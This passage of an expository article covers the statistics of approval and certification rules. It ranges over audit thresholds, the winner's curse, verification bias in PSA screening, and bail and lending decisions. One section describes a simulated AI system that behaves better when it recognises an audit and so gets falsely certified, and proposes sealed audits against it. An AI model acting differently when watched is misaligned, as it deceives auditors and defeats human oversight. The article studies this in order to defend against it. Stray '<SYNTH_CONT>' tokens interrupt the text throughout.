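Halving nearly eliminates false certifications, but it withholds certification from 79% of acceptable systems. The standard soon becomes so strict that a system passes only if it has no failures in 400 trials, which an acceptable system achieves about 3 times in 10,000. Over the 24 audits, halving prevents an average of about 0.25 false certifications and loses about 12 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a false certification does nearly 50 times as much harm as a wrongful withholding, which is hard to believe when the system only just fails the standard.

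deVadoss favours alpha-investing over the constant 5%, which he says "gives nothing" by way of a guarantee. In his own simulation, though, the constant 5% did slightly better in all three columns. The case for alpha-investing is that it limits the last column to about 5% even if most systems that come for audit are unacceptable. A constant 5% doesn't, because a pool made up entirely of bad systems would produce nothing but false certifications.

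### A system that recognises the test

These calculations all assume that the system behaves the same way during the audit as in use. deVadoss also simulated a system with a 6% failure rate in use that fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. The auditor allows up to 11 failures in 400 trials, which should keep false certifications below 2.5%. If the system never recognises the test, the auditor wrongly certifies it 0.2% of the time. This rises to 8.7% if the system recognises half of the trials as tests, and to 74.3% if it recognises all of them.

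A longer audit would make matters worse in the last case. The auditor would be measuring the wrong failure rate, 2.4%, which is well within the limit, and more trials would increase the auditor's confidence in it.

His remedy is a sealed audit. The auditor randomly chooses some of the tasks that the system will receive in real use, commits to the choice in an encrypted record, and grades those tasks afterwards. Nothing distinguishes the audited tasks from the others, so the system can't behave better on them. In the simulation, the false certification rate stayed at 0.2% however good the system was at recognising tests. The audit needs independent graders and real use to sample from, so a developer deciding on a first release would have to rely on internal use or a small trial. The results come entirely from simulations, without any real AI system.

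### Choosing the best scorer

A developer can raise its false approval rate without testing any candidate twice, by testing several and submitting only the one that scores highest. For example, suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the rule requires 75%. If each answers its own random set of 100 questions, each has a 16% chance of scoring 75 or more by luck. The highest of the ten scores averages about 77, and the checkpoint with that score passes 83% of the time.

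This is called the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the example, the developer can easily correct for this by testing the winning checkpoint on 100 new questions and ignoring its old score. Its expected score is then 70 again, and its chance of passing is back to 16%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much public leaderboards for AI models overstate the winner's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, which the paper estimates is 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. The paper also ranked models on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The leader's first score was off by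 an average of 2.4 points, and the paper's correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

Approving every candidate that scores above a cut-off also inflates the scores of those approved, even when candidates are considered one at a time, because the rule favours lucky measurements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that tests a proposed change to itself and keeps it if performance seems to improve. Suppose the change really lowers performance by 1 point, and the measurement has a typical error of 1 point. The system keeps the change about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured improvement averages about 0.5 points, which is about 1.5 points too high. A developer that reviewed only the accepted changes would see a series of apparent gains.

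### When fresh data don't remove the curse

Testing on new questions works for the ten checkpoints because luck on one set doesn't carry over to another. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this doesn't help if the evaluation itself has a consistent error.

To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 99 mg, then falls to zero at 100 mg. A researcher has unlimited data from randomly chosen doses and fits a straight line to them. The line's typical error is less than 6% of the maximum benefit. But the line keeps rising to the end, so the researcher picks 100 mg and predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit, when the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data in half and fitting a new line to the second half gives the same prediction.

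A more flexible model could follow the sudden drop, but researchers keep such models from fitting noise by pulling uncertain estimates towards zero, which distorts the predictions in similar ways each time. Bastani and colleagues prove that the resulting false gains can be large even when the model is accurate on past data, stable from sample to sample and flexible enough to represent the truth.

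A developer that uses an AI grader to choose among checkpoints faces the same risk. If the grader overrates confident but wrong answers, the chosen checkpoint will tend to give many of them. Testing it on new questions would remove the effect of luck on its score, but the same grader would overrate the new answers too. The developer needs to check a sample of the checkpoint's answers with a more reliable method, such as human experts or hidden tests.

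This mistake is common in research on business and policy decisions. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over ten years that used data to design a better way of making decisions and then estimated the improvement. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose those decisions.

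They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 American locations to see how large the false gains could be. The simulation was based on earlier research that had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. No assignment could raise overall employment in the simulation, but a method from that research still produced an estimated gain of about 60%. Two other kinds of predictive model gave smaller false gains. Re-estimating the models on resampled data removed most of the false gain for only one of the three.

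If past assignments were random, researchers can instead use real outcomes, looking only at refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them and giving more weight to those who were unlikely to go there. This avoids the bias, but with 43 locations few refugees qualify, and in the simulation the estimates were too erratic to be useful. Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with the refugee researchers before publishing it, and one of the two teams has since supported its claim with estimates that don't depend on a predictive model. That team's policy may well work, even though its original method could show similar gains for a policy that did nothing.

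## Checking people whom a medical test did not flag

Doctors mostly reserve definitive examinations, such as biopsies after a PSA test, for people whom a screening test has flagged. This distorts studies of the test's accuracy, a problem called *verification bias* that used to be very common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

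A screening test can be described as an approval rule in which healthy people are the acceptable candidates. A normal result approves a person as healthy, and an abnormal result withholds approval. True status is known only for people with abnormal results, so a screening programme can count its false alarms but not the ill people it approved.

| Medical term | Meaning | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
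| Sensitivity | Share of ill people whom the test flags | One minus the false approval rate |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people whom the test clears | One minus the wrongful withholding rate |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are ill | Share of withheld cases that are unacceptable |
| Negative predictive value | Share of cleared people who are healthy | Success rate among approved cases |

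"Sensitivity" therefore means something different here than in Pollanen's work on AI models, where it is the share of good models that a gate keeps.

A screening programme can check for cases its test missed by examining some of the people it cleared. A lender has more difficulty learning whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because it would have to lend to some of them.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

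Suppose 1,000 people take a test. Doctors examine all 200 who test positive and a random 80 of the 800 who test negative.

| Test result | Ill | Healthy | Not examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 120 | 80 | 0 | 200 |
| Negative | 4 | 76 | 720 | 800 |

Using only the 280 people examined gives a sensitivity of 120/124, or 96.8%, and a specificity of 76/156, or 48.7%. The test would seem to detect nearly every ill person but wrongly flag about half of the healthy ones.

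Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Of the 80 negatives examined, 4 (5%) were ill. Doctors chose those 80 at random, so about 5% of all 800 negatives, or 40 people, should be ill and the other 760 healthy. The corrected sensitivity is 120/160, or 75.0%, and the corrected specificity is 760/840, or 90.5%. The test therefore misses a quarter of ill people, rather than 3%, and falsely flags fewer than one in ten healthy people.

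The general formula is:

corrected sensitivity = (P × p) / (P × p + N × n)

P and N are the numbers of people who test positive and negative, and p and n are the shares found to be ill among those examined in each group.

In this example, the correction doesn't change the predictive values (60% of flagged people are ill and 95% of cleared people are healthy), because each is calculated only among people with the same test result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that this holds only when the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination.

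### Weighting by the chance of an examination

*Inverse probability weighting*, the method that counted each hard case answered by the abstaining classifier A as five cases, gives the same result here. It weights each examined person by one divided by their chance of being examined, so each person who tested positive counts as 1 and each who tested negative counts as 10. The 4 ill people who tested negative count as 40 and the 76 healthy ones as 760, so the sensitivity is again 75.0% and the specificity 90.5%.

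Weighting is convenient when some people are more likely than others to be examined. Suppose the 800 negatives include 200 people over 70, of whom 20 are ill, and 600 younger people, of whom 20 are also ill. Doctors examine 60 people from each age group and find 6 ill in the older group and 2 in the younger. Treating these 120 people as one random sample would give an estimate of 53 ill negatives and a sensitivity of 69%. With weights, each older person examined counts as 200/60, or about 3.3, people and each younger one as 10. The estimate is then 20 ill people in each group, and the sensitivity is 75% again.

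Both methods assume that, among people with the same recorded information, those whom doctors examine are as likely to be ill as the others. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being examined, as with classifiers that abstain.

### When doctors pick out the worrying cases

The assumption fails if doctors act on something they don't record. Suppose they examine 80 negatives who look unwell, and 12 (15%) turn out to be ill. The correction would apply that rate to all 800 negatives and estimate that 120 are ill, which gives a sensitivity of 50%. The true figures are still 40 ill and a sensitivity of 75%.

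If the researchers know that doctors were choosing the more worrying cases, they can set limits on the number of ill negatives. Doctors found 12, so there are at least that many. There are probably no more than 120, because the people doctors passed over should be healthier on average than those they chose. The sensitivity is therefore between 50% and 91%. This range includes the true value but is too wide to be of much use.

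If healthier people are more willing to have an invasive examination, the correction will instead underestimate how many ill people the test cleared.

### When few missed cases turn up

Even a random sample can be too small to estimate a test's sensitivity precisely. Doctors found 4 ill people among the 80 sampled negatives, which gives exact binomial limits of 1.4% and 12.3% on the share of all negatives who are ill. The test's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 55% to 92%. If doctors had found no ill people in the sample, the formula would have given a sensitivity of 100%.

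Angel Cronin and Andrew Vickers measured this problem in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. They simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, and judged the test by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. The true AUC was 0.75. When 10% of people had the definitive examination, mostly those with high scores, the corrected AUC was about right on average. But the middle 95% of the results ran from 0.58 to 0.86, which is no more precise than a study of about 100 people who all had the examination.

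Which people were examined mattered more than how many. Spreading the same number of examinations more evenly narrowed the range to 0.68 to 0.82. Examining six times as many people, or 60% of the total, but hardly any of the 40% with the lowest scores, gave a wider range of 0.55 to 0.82.

Published studies have had the same problem. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a self-sampling test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%. The estimate from a heart disease study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

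### Correcting the accuracy of the PSA test

Rinaa Punglia and colleagues (2003) corrected estimates of the PSA test's accuracy for prostate cancer, using a screening study of 6,691 men in St. Louis. Only 705 had a biopsy, because their PSA was above 2.6 ng/ml or a physical examination had raised suspicion. Karr (2003) explains in *Lowdown on PSA levels* that the team modelled how cancer in these men was related to factors such as PSA, age, race and family history. They then used the model to estimate how many of the other men had cancer. They concluded that the usual threshold of about 4 ng/ml missed 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men, and they suggested considering a threshold of 2.6 ng/ml.

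Punglia and colleagues acknowledged that some unrecorded factor might have influenced both who had a biopsy and who had cancer. Cronin and Vickers found that the corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60 implied that none of the roughly 2,300 men in that age group with a PSA below 0.9 had cancer. One cancer among them would have lowered the AUC to about 0.78. Cronin and Vickers thought the real number could be well over 100, judging by a trial in which men had biopsies whatever their PSA.

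### What biopsies of men with normal PSA found

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. After seven years, its researchers asked every man without a cancer diagnosis to have a biopsy. Ian Thompson and colleagues (2004) analysed 2,950 men in the placebo group whose PSA had never risen above 4 and whose physical examinations had been normal. Biopsies found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%), according to American Family Physician (2005).

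The next table breaks this down by PSA level, using the trial's figures as given in *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men*. High-grade cancers are more likely to grow quickly and spread.

| PSA (ng/ml) | Any cancer | High-grade cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 23.9% | 4.6% |
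| 3.1 to 4.0 | 26.9% | 6.7% |

The imaging study that cites these figures found no significant cancers among its own 42 patients with a PSA below 2. This is consistent with the trial, whose rates imply fewer than one such cancer in a group of that size.

Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, used the trial to measure the test's error rates. They studied 5,587 men with at least one biopsy, including men the test had flagged, and 21.9% of the 5,587 had cancer. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

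| PSA that triggers a biopsy | Cancers missed (false approval rate) | Healthy men flagged (wrongful withholding rate) | Success rate among cleared men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16.6% | 61.1% | 89% |
| 2.1 | 47.4% | 27.5% | 84% |
| 3.1 | 67.8% | 13.3% | 82% |
| 4.1 | 79.5% | 6.2% | 81% |
| Clear everyone | 100% | 0% | 78% |

Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 4.1 increases the share of cancers missed nearly fivefold, but lowers the share of cleared men who don't have cancer by only 8 points. At 4.1 the test misses four cancers in five, and the share of cleared men who don't have cancer is barely higher than if every man were cleared without a test.

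*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy of prostate-specific antigen (PSA)* combined 14 studies of patients with symptoms and estimated a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 20% at a threshold of 4, almost the reverse of the trial's 20.5% and 93.8%. Verification bias would raise the estimated sensitivity and lower the estimated specificity, but so might the difference between patients with symptoms and healthy volunteers, and we can't tell from these figures which explains the gap.

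Punglia's correction came much closer, estimating that the usual threshold misses 65% of cancers in older men. That is still below the trial's 79.5%, as one would expect if the model undercounted cancers at low PSA levels. But the comparison isn't exact, because the trial admitted only men with a PSA of 3 or less, which probably made its cancers harder for the test to catch.

### Men who declined the biopsy

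The trial didn't fully eliminate verification bias, because it could ask men to have a biopsy but not require it. About 17% of the men eligible for Thompson's analysis, roughly 620, declined. The cancer rate among all eligible men would be 12.6% if none of those who declined had cancer and 29.9% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If the men who declined had between half and twice the cancer rate of those who agreed, the overall rate would be between about 14% and 18%.

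The error rates in the table above are less certain because only 65.2% of the men in that analysis had a biopsy. Under the same extreme assumptions, the cancer rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 14% to 49%.

Men who have biopsies differ from those who don't. SWOG, the research network that ran the trial, compared it with a later one that left biopsies up to men and their doctors. At the same PSA level, men were more likely to have a biopsy if they were younger, healthier, better educated or married, or had a family history of prostate cancer. In the later trial, men who took statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) seemed to have a lower risk of prostate cancer. The earlier trial, which had asked everyone to have a biopsy, showed no such difference, so the SWOG team concluded that the apparent protection probably came from differences in who had biopsies.

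### Cancers that the biopsy missed

A biopsy can also be wrong. The National Cancer Institute's *Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT)* explains that doctors took at least six small pieces of tissue from each prostate, so they could miss a tumour elsewhere in it. If biopsies missed the same share of cancers at every PSA level, the test's estimated sensitivity would still be right, although both the men it flagged and those it did not would have more cancers than doctors counted.

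Biopsies probably don't find the same share of cancers in men with high and low PSA. Finasteride shrinks the prostate, which makes existing tumours easier to find. At first the trial seemed to show that the drug caused high-grade cancer, which doctors found in 6.4% of men taking it and 5.1% of men on placebo. The institute now attributes the difference at least partly to better detection. Benign enlargement makes tumours harder to find and also raises PSA. Biopsies may therefore miss more cancers in men with a high PSA, which would make the PSA test look less sensitive than it is.

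Researchers sometimes avoid an invasive examination by waiting to see whether people with normal results become ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray examination. For the other 74, researchers relied on finding no evidence of a clot during follow-up. This weaker check can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high, because researchers record a clot that dissolves unnoticed as a correct normal result.

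### Whether the missed cancers mattered

Many doctors doubted that finding more of these cancers would help patients. In an editorial on Thompson's results, Carter argued that a 15% cancer rate was unsurprising, because autopsies often find prostate cancer, and that cancers at low PSA levels were less likely to be significant. Only 2.3% of the men in Thompson's analysis had high-grade cancer. Counting only those cancers as illness raises the success rate among cleared men from 84.8% to 97.7%. It also makes PSA look like a better test. Ankerst and colleagues report an AUC of 0.68 for any cancer, 0.78 for high-grade cancer and 0.83 for the most aggressive grades.

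However, the National Cancer Institute cites an analysis that classed 75% of the trial's cancers as clinically significant, meaning that some doctors would treat them. William Catalona, who supervised the St. Louis study, told Karr that a lower threshold would mostly lead to earlier biopsies for men who were going to have them anyway. About half of the men with a PSA between 2.6 and 4.1 saw it rise above 4.1 within four years.

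Biopsies of men whom the PSA test did not flag can show how many cancers it misses, but the harm from missing one depends on what would have happened to the man without treatment. *Prostate-specific antigen levels in the United States* calculated that lowering the threshold to 2.5 would double the number of American men with an abnormal result, to as many as 6 million, and opposed the change until there was evidence that screening worked. Anthony D'Amico, one of Punglia's co-authors, agreed that the new threshold would matter only if trials showed that PSA testing reduced deaths.

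### Planning the checks in advance

Even with newer statistical methods, researchers still need to examine people with normal results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) compared corrections for this bias in a study of 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA test. Doctors recommended a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Only one of the 221 men with three negative results had a biopsy, because a computer program had detected something on his scan.

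Day and colleagues prefer *multiple imputation*, which fills in each missing biopsy result with a plausible value from a statistical model, repeats this many times and combines the answers. It is easier to use than the Begg–Greenes method when there are several tests, but it too assumes that results are missing at random. Both methods raised the estimated specificity of all three tests and left estimated sensitivity about the same. The stable sensitivity is weak evidence that the tests missed few cancers, because one man's biopsy was the only direct information about 221 men. Day and colleagues recommend that future studies examine a random share of people who test negative.

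The share of negatives to examine should depend on how many missed cases it is likely to contain. In a programme ten times as large as the invented example, with 8,000 negatives, examining 640 at random would find about 32 ill people. The limits on sensitivity would be about 68% and 81%, rather than 55% and 92%. The same arithmetic applies to checking withheld AI models at random. For high-grade prostate cancer, finding 32 missed cases would require biopsies of about 1,400 men with normal PSA. Nearly all of them would undergo an uncomfortable procedure, with some risk of complications, for no benefit to themselves.

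## Estimating outcomes for refused defendants and borrowers

Doctors can invite men with normal PSA results to have a biopsy, but a judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing him, and a lender can find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from similar people whom another judge released or another lender approved, or they can calculate how much those outcomes could change the result.

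### Testing an algorithm on lenient judges' cases

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. The lenient judges' records therefore include outcomes for the kind of defendants strict judges detain. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called *contraction*, which uses these records to test whether an algorithm would make better release decisions than the strict judges.

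Suppose lenient judges heard 1,000 cases and released 800 defendants, of whom 160 failed to return. Stricter judges heard another 1,000 cases and released 600 defendants, of whom 90 failed to return. The comparison works like this:

1. Take the 800 defendants whom the lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's prediction of how likely each was to fail to return.
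3. Detain, on paper, the 200 with the highest predicted risk. That leaves 600, the same number that the strict judges released.
4. Count the failures among those 600.

If 100 of the 200 removed defendants failed to return, 60 failures remain. The algorithm would then have had 60 failures, compared with 90 for the strict judges, with the same number of people released. This calculation uses only observed outcomes.

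The comparison also helps estimate the difference in wrongful detentions, even though nobody knows how many of the detained would have returned. The strict judges released 510 people who came back, and the algorithm would have released 540 who would come back. If the two caseloads contain equally many such people, the algorithm would wrongly detain 30 fewer of them. The same reasoning showed that Rule D was better than Rule A when both approved 76 candidates.

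### What contraction assumes

The judges' caseloads have to be comparable. If the lenient judges sit on days when the charges are minor, their defendants would be easier to release safely, and the algorithm would look better than it is. Researchers can check whether recorded charges and criminal histories are similar across judges, but not whether the defendants differ in ways that nobody recorded.

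The method also needs enough cases from sufficiently lenient judges. With 1,000 cases on each side, a gap of 30 failures is about two and a half times the typical chance variation, but with only 100 on each side, the equivalent gap of 3 failures could easily be due to chance. The lenient judges released 80% of defendants, so we can't use their records to estimate what would happen if a court released 90%.

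Contraction also tests the algorithm only in combination with the lenient judges. Those judges have already detained 200 people, perhaps for reasons that aren't in the data, and the algorithm chooses only among the rest. An algorithm working alone would rank all 1,000 defendants. If it released 50 of the people whom the lenient judges had detained, failures could be as high as 110, which is worse than the strict judges' 90. The algorithm is certain to do no worse than the strict judges only if it would release no more than 30 of those 200. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) make the general point that such estimates are a single value from the range that the data allow.

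### Bail decisions in New York City

The best-known application is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, who used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released, and compared its choices with the judges'. In one policy simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly means failing to appear, by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

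If those estimates are right, the judges were releasing many people who were likely to abscond and detaining many others who would have returned. A court that looked only at how many released defendants came back could not have discovered that it was detaining people who would have returned.

Critics may object that judges have aims other than the one the algorithm predicts. A judge who is mainly worried about violence might sensibly detain a man who would certainly turn up for his trial, and a judge who is worried about racial inequality might not want to follow the predictions at all. Kleinberg and his colleagues checked both cases and found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These results answer the objection only for aims that can be measured in the data. If a judge released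 someone because he was the only carer for a sick parent, and he then missed his court date, the release would count as a mistake by the algorithm's measure.

The other objection is that judges see things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom or who has come to support him. A detained defendant might therefore be a worse risk than a released one with the same record. Contraction avoids some of this problem because it uses only released defendants, but simulations that re-rank everyone require an assumption about the detained. Kleinberg and his colleagues recalculated their results under several assumptions about how much more often the detained would have failed to appear. Rambachan and colleagues later turned this approach into a general method.

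All of these figures come from past decisions and show what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. A judge who only sees the algorithm's prediction may decide differently.

### Reject inference

Lenders have tried for decades to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called *reject inference*. They usually start from the default rate among approved applicants with similar credit scores and adjust it. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in three credit-score bands.

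| Credit score | Approved | Defaults among approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 350 | 7 (2%) | 50 |
| Middle | 200 | 10 (5%) | 100 |
| Low | 50 | 6 (12%) | 250 |
| Total | 600 | 23 (3.8%) | 400 |

If refused applicants would default as often as approved ones in the same score band, 36 of the 400 would default, or 9%. That is more than twice the rate among approved borrowers, because most of the refused applicants have low scores. But the loan officers may have had good reasons for refusing those people, so the lender might assume that refused applicants are two or three times as likely to default as approved ones in each band.

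| Assumed default rate of the refused, within each band | Refused who would default | False approval rate | Wrongful withholding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the approved | 36 | 39% | 39% |
| Twice as high | 72 | 24% | 36% |
| Three times as high | 108 | 18% | 34% |

The wrongful withholding rate barely changes across the three assumptions, because most refused applicants would repay under all of them. The false approval rate falls by more than half. Within this range, a lender can therefore be fairly sure that it refuses more than a third of the applicants who would repay, but it has little idea what share of the applicants who would default it refuses.

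Even a small difference can change whether the lender should lend. Suppose it earns $150 on a loan that is repaid and loses $1,000 on a default, so that it breaks even when 13% of borrowers default. It should then lend to all 400 refused applicants as a group under the first assumption and to none under the second. Reject inference can't settle this, because the answer comes from the multiplier the lender chose. Training a new credit score on the filled-in outcomes doesn't help either, because they enlarge the data set without adding information about anyone the lender refused.

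A lender sometimes has information about refused applicants, because many of them borrow elsewhere. Default on another product, such as a credit card, can serve as a proxy for default on the refused loan. Suppose the two outcomes match for 95% of approved borrowers, and 10% of refused applicants default on a card. If the match is equally good among refused applicants, the outcomes differ for only 5% of them, so between 5% and 15% would have defaulted on the loan. That range still includes the lender's break-even rate of 13% in the example. The match might also be worse for refused applicants, particularly if the loan was much larger than their card limit.

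### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published a more ambitious solution in 1979. It tries to estimate the hidden difference between approved and refused applicants from the pattern of approvals. For lending, the model has two equations:

approve if a(record) + u > 0

repay if b(record) + v > 0

Here a and b are scores based on the applicant's record. The terms u and v stand for everything else that affects approval and repayment, and each follows the standard bell curve. The important number is ρ, the correlation between u and v. It is higher when loan officers are better at spotting risks the record doesn't show, and zero when they know nothing useful beyond the record.

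An approval is more informative when it is surprising. An applicant whose record gave him a 10% chance of approval must have had something unrecorded in his favour. On average, his u is about 1.75, compared with 0.2 for an applicant who had a 90% chance. If the surprising approvals repay better than their records suggest, then whatever impressed the loan officer also predicts repayment. The model estimates the strength of this effect and uses it to predict how refused applicants would have repaid.

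In Heckman's original version, the analyst first models who gets approved, then calculates the average u for each approved person and adds it as a variable to the model of outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, analysts usually estimate both models together.

The estimate depends heavily on having something that affects approval but has no other connection with repayment, such as which loan officer happened to read the file. Without it, the effect of u can be separated from the effect of the record only by relying on the shape of the bell curve. Over much of its range, the average u changes almost in a straight line with the approval score, so the two effects are hard to tell apart, and assuming a slightly different shape can give a very different answer.

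Under Rule A, there is nothing to estimate ρ from. The approved row has 72 good candidates and 4 bad ones. The model fits those approvals perfectly with many values of ρ, but these values imply different outcomes for the 24 withheld candidates. About 1 of them is bad if ρ is zero, and 5 or 6 are if ρ is 0.5. The true number, 16, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.88.

In 2003, John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas tested models of this kind using data from a lender that had accepted nearly all its applicants and knew which ones it would normally have refused. A credit score trained only on the normal approvals was almost as accurate as one trained on everybody, and a joint model like Heckman's sometimes gave a small improvement. The missing outcomes had a larger effect on the lender's estimate of the score's accuracy. When a score trained on low-risk borrowers was tested on other low-risk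 borrowers, as most lenders would test it, it could look much more accurate than it was.

### Approving some refusals at random

A lender can learn about refused applicants directly by lending to some of them. If the lender chooses them at random, no hidden judgement by a loan officer affects who gets a loan, and the lender doesn't need a multiplier or a bell curve to estimate outcomes.

Suppose the lender in the example approves 40 of its 400 refusals at random and 8 of them default. The estimated default rate among the refused is then 20%, which gives a false approval rate of 22% and a wrongful withholding rate of 36%. The lender would expect a default rate of 9% if refused and approved applicants in the same band defaulted at the same rate. The estimated rate is just over twice that, so the lender should have used a multiplier of just over two.

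Forty loans are too few to show whether lending to the whole group would lose money. The exact binomial limits on the default rate are 9% and 36%, and the break-even rate of 13% lies between them. With 200 loans and 40 defaults, the limits would be about 15% and 26%, and the lender could conclude that it shouldn't lend to the whole group. The 200 loans would lose $16,000. The lender could reduce this loss by making more of the test loans to people just below its cut-off and fewer to the riskiest, then weighting the results by each person's chance of getting a loan, as in the medical studies.

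Whether the experiment is worth the money depends on how many similar applicants will come later. IBM Research (2021) describes a method that treats each approval as both a bet and a source of information, and chooses a policy to maximise the total return, with future returns discounted. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 40% chance that 9% of refused applicants would default and a 60% chance that 20% would. Lending to 200 of them loses about $5,900 on average. But if the default rate is 9%, the lender makes $46.50 on each later applicant it would otherwise have refused. Ignoring discounting, the experiment pays for itself on average if more than about 320 such applicants follow.

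A court would find random approvals much harder to justify than a lender would, since a bad release may harm a stranger. Differences between judges are useful because they produce something close to random approvals without anyone deliberately releasing a person they consider dangerous.

### Cases that nobody approves

Some kinds of applicant or defendant are never approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Even lenient judges release none of them, so there are no observed outcomes to weight, and a model can only extrapolate from defendants on lesser charges.

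De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest using the experts' agreement instead. If a case has less than a 5% chance of approval, they treat the experts' prediction as its true outcome and add the case to the data. They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, which was known only for reports the workers had investigated.

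On the real data, the additions made little difference to measured accuracy, because few reports were so clear that the workers almost always dismissed them. The researchers also made a partly artificial version of the data in which the workers were right to dismiss many more reports. On this version, a model trained only on investigated reports wrongly predicted high risks for many of the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated reports did not reveal the problem.

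This approach is reasonable for training a model when the experts know what they are doing, but it can't be used to evaluate the experts, because treating unanimous refusals as correct sets the wrongful withholding rate for those cases to zero by assumption. If every judge shares the same prejudice against a group, the method treats the resulting refusals as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they plan to study that possibility.

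### Bounds that assume nothing

An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still use the best and worst cases. For Rule A, as the first section showed, the false approval rate is between 14.3% and 100%, and the wrongful withholding rate is between 0% and 25%. Both rates are highest when all 24 withheld candidates are acceptable.

Even these wide ranges can be enough to make a decision. Suppose x of the 24 withheld candidates are acceptable, which leaves 28 − x unacceptable candidates in the whole pool. If a false approval does 5 times as much harm as a wrongful withholding, Rule A's errors do 20 + x units of harm, while approving all 100 candidates would do 5 × (28 − x) units. Rule A is therefore better than approving everything unless at least 20 of the 24 withheld candidates are acceptable. It is always better than withholding everything, which would do 72 + x units of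 harm. A developer that can show x is below 20 doesn't need a more precise estimate to justify using the rule.

### Narrowing the bounds with several decision-makers

Data from more than one judge makes the ranges narrower. The strict judges in the earlier example released 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 failed to return. From these figures alone, between 9% and 49% of all defendants would fail to return if released. The lenient judges' figures give a range of 16% to 36%. If the caseloads are comparable, both ranges apply to both groups, so the strict judges' error rates must be consistent with an overall failure rate between 16% and 36%.

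| Strict judges | From their own record | Using the lenient judges' record too |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would fail to return | 9% to 49% | 16% to 36% |
| False approval rate | 18% to 100% | 25% to 56% |
| Wrongful withholding rate | 0% to 44% | 20% to 39% |

The strict judges' own record is consistent with no wrongful detentions, but the lenient judges' record shows that at least a fifth of the defendants who would have returned to court were in jail.

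Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such data can give an exact answer instead of a range. They treat the assignment of a judge as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the decision but has no other link to the outcome. With two groups of judges, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. In the example, the lenient judges had 20 more releases and 7 more failures per 100 cases, so the formula gives 35% as the share of all defendants who would fail to return.

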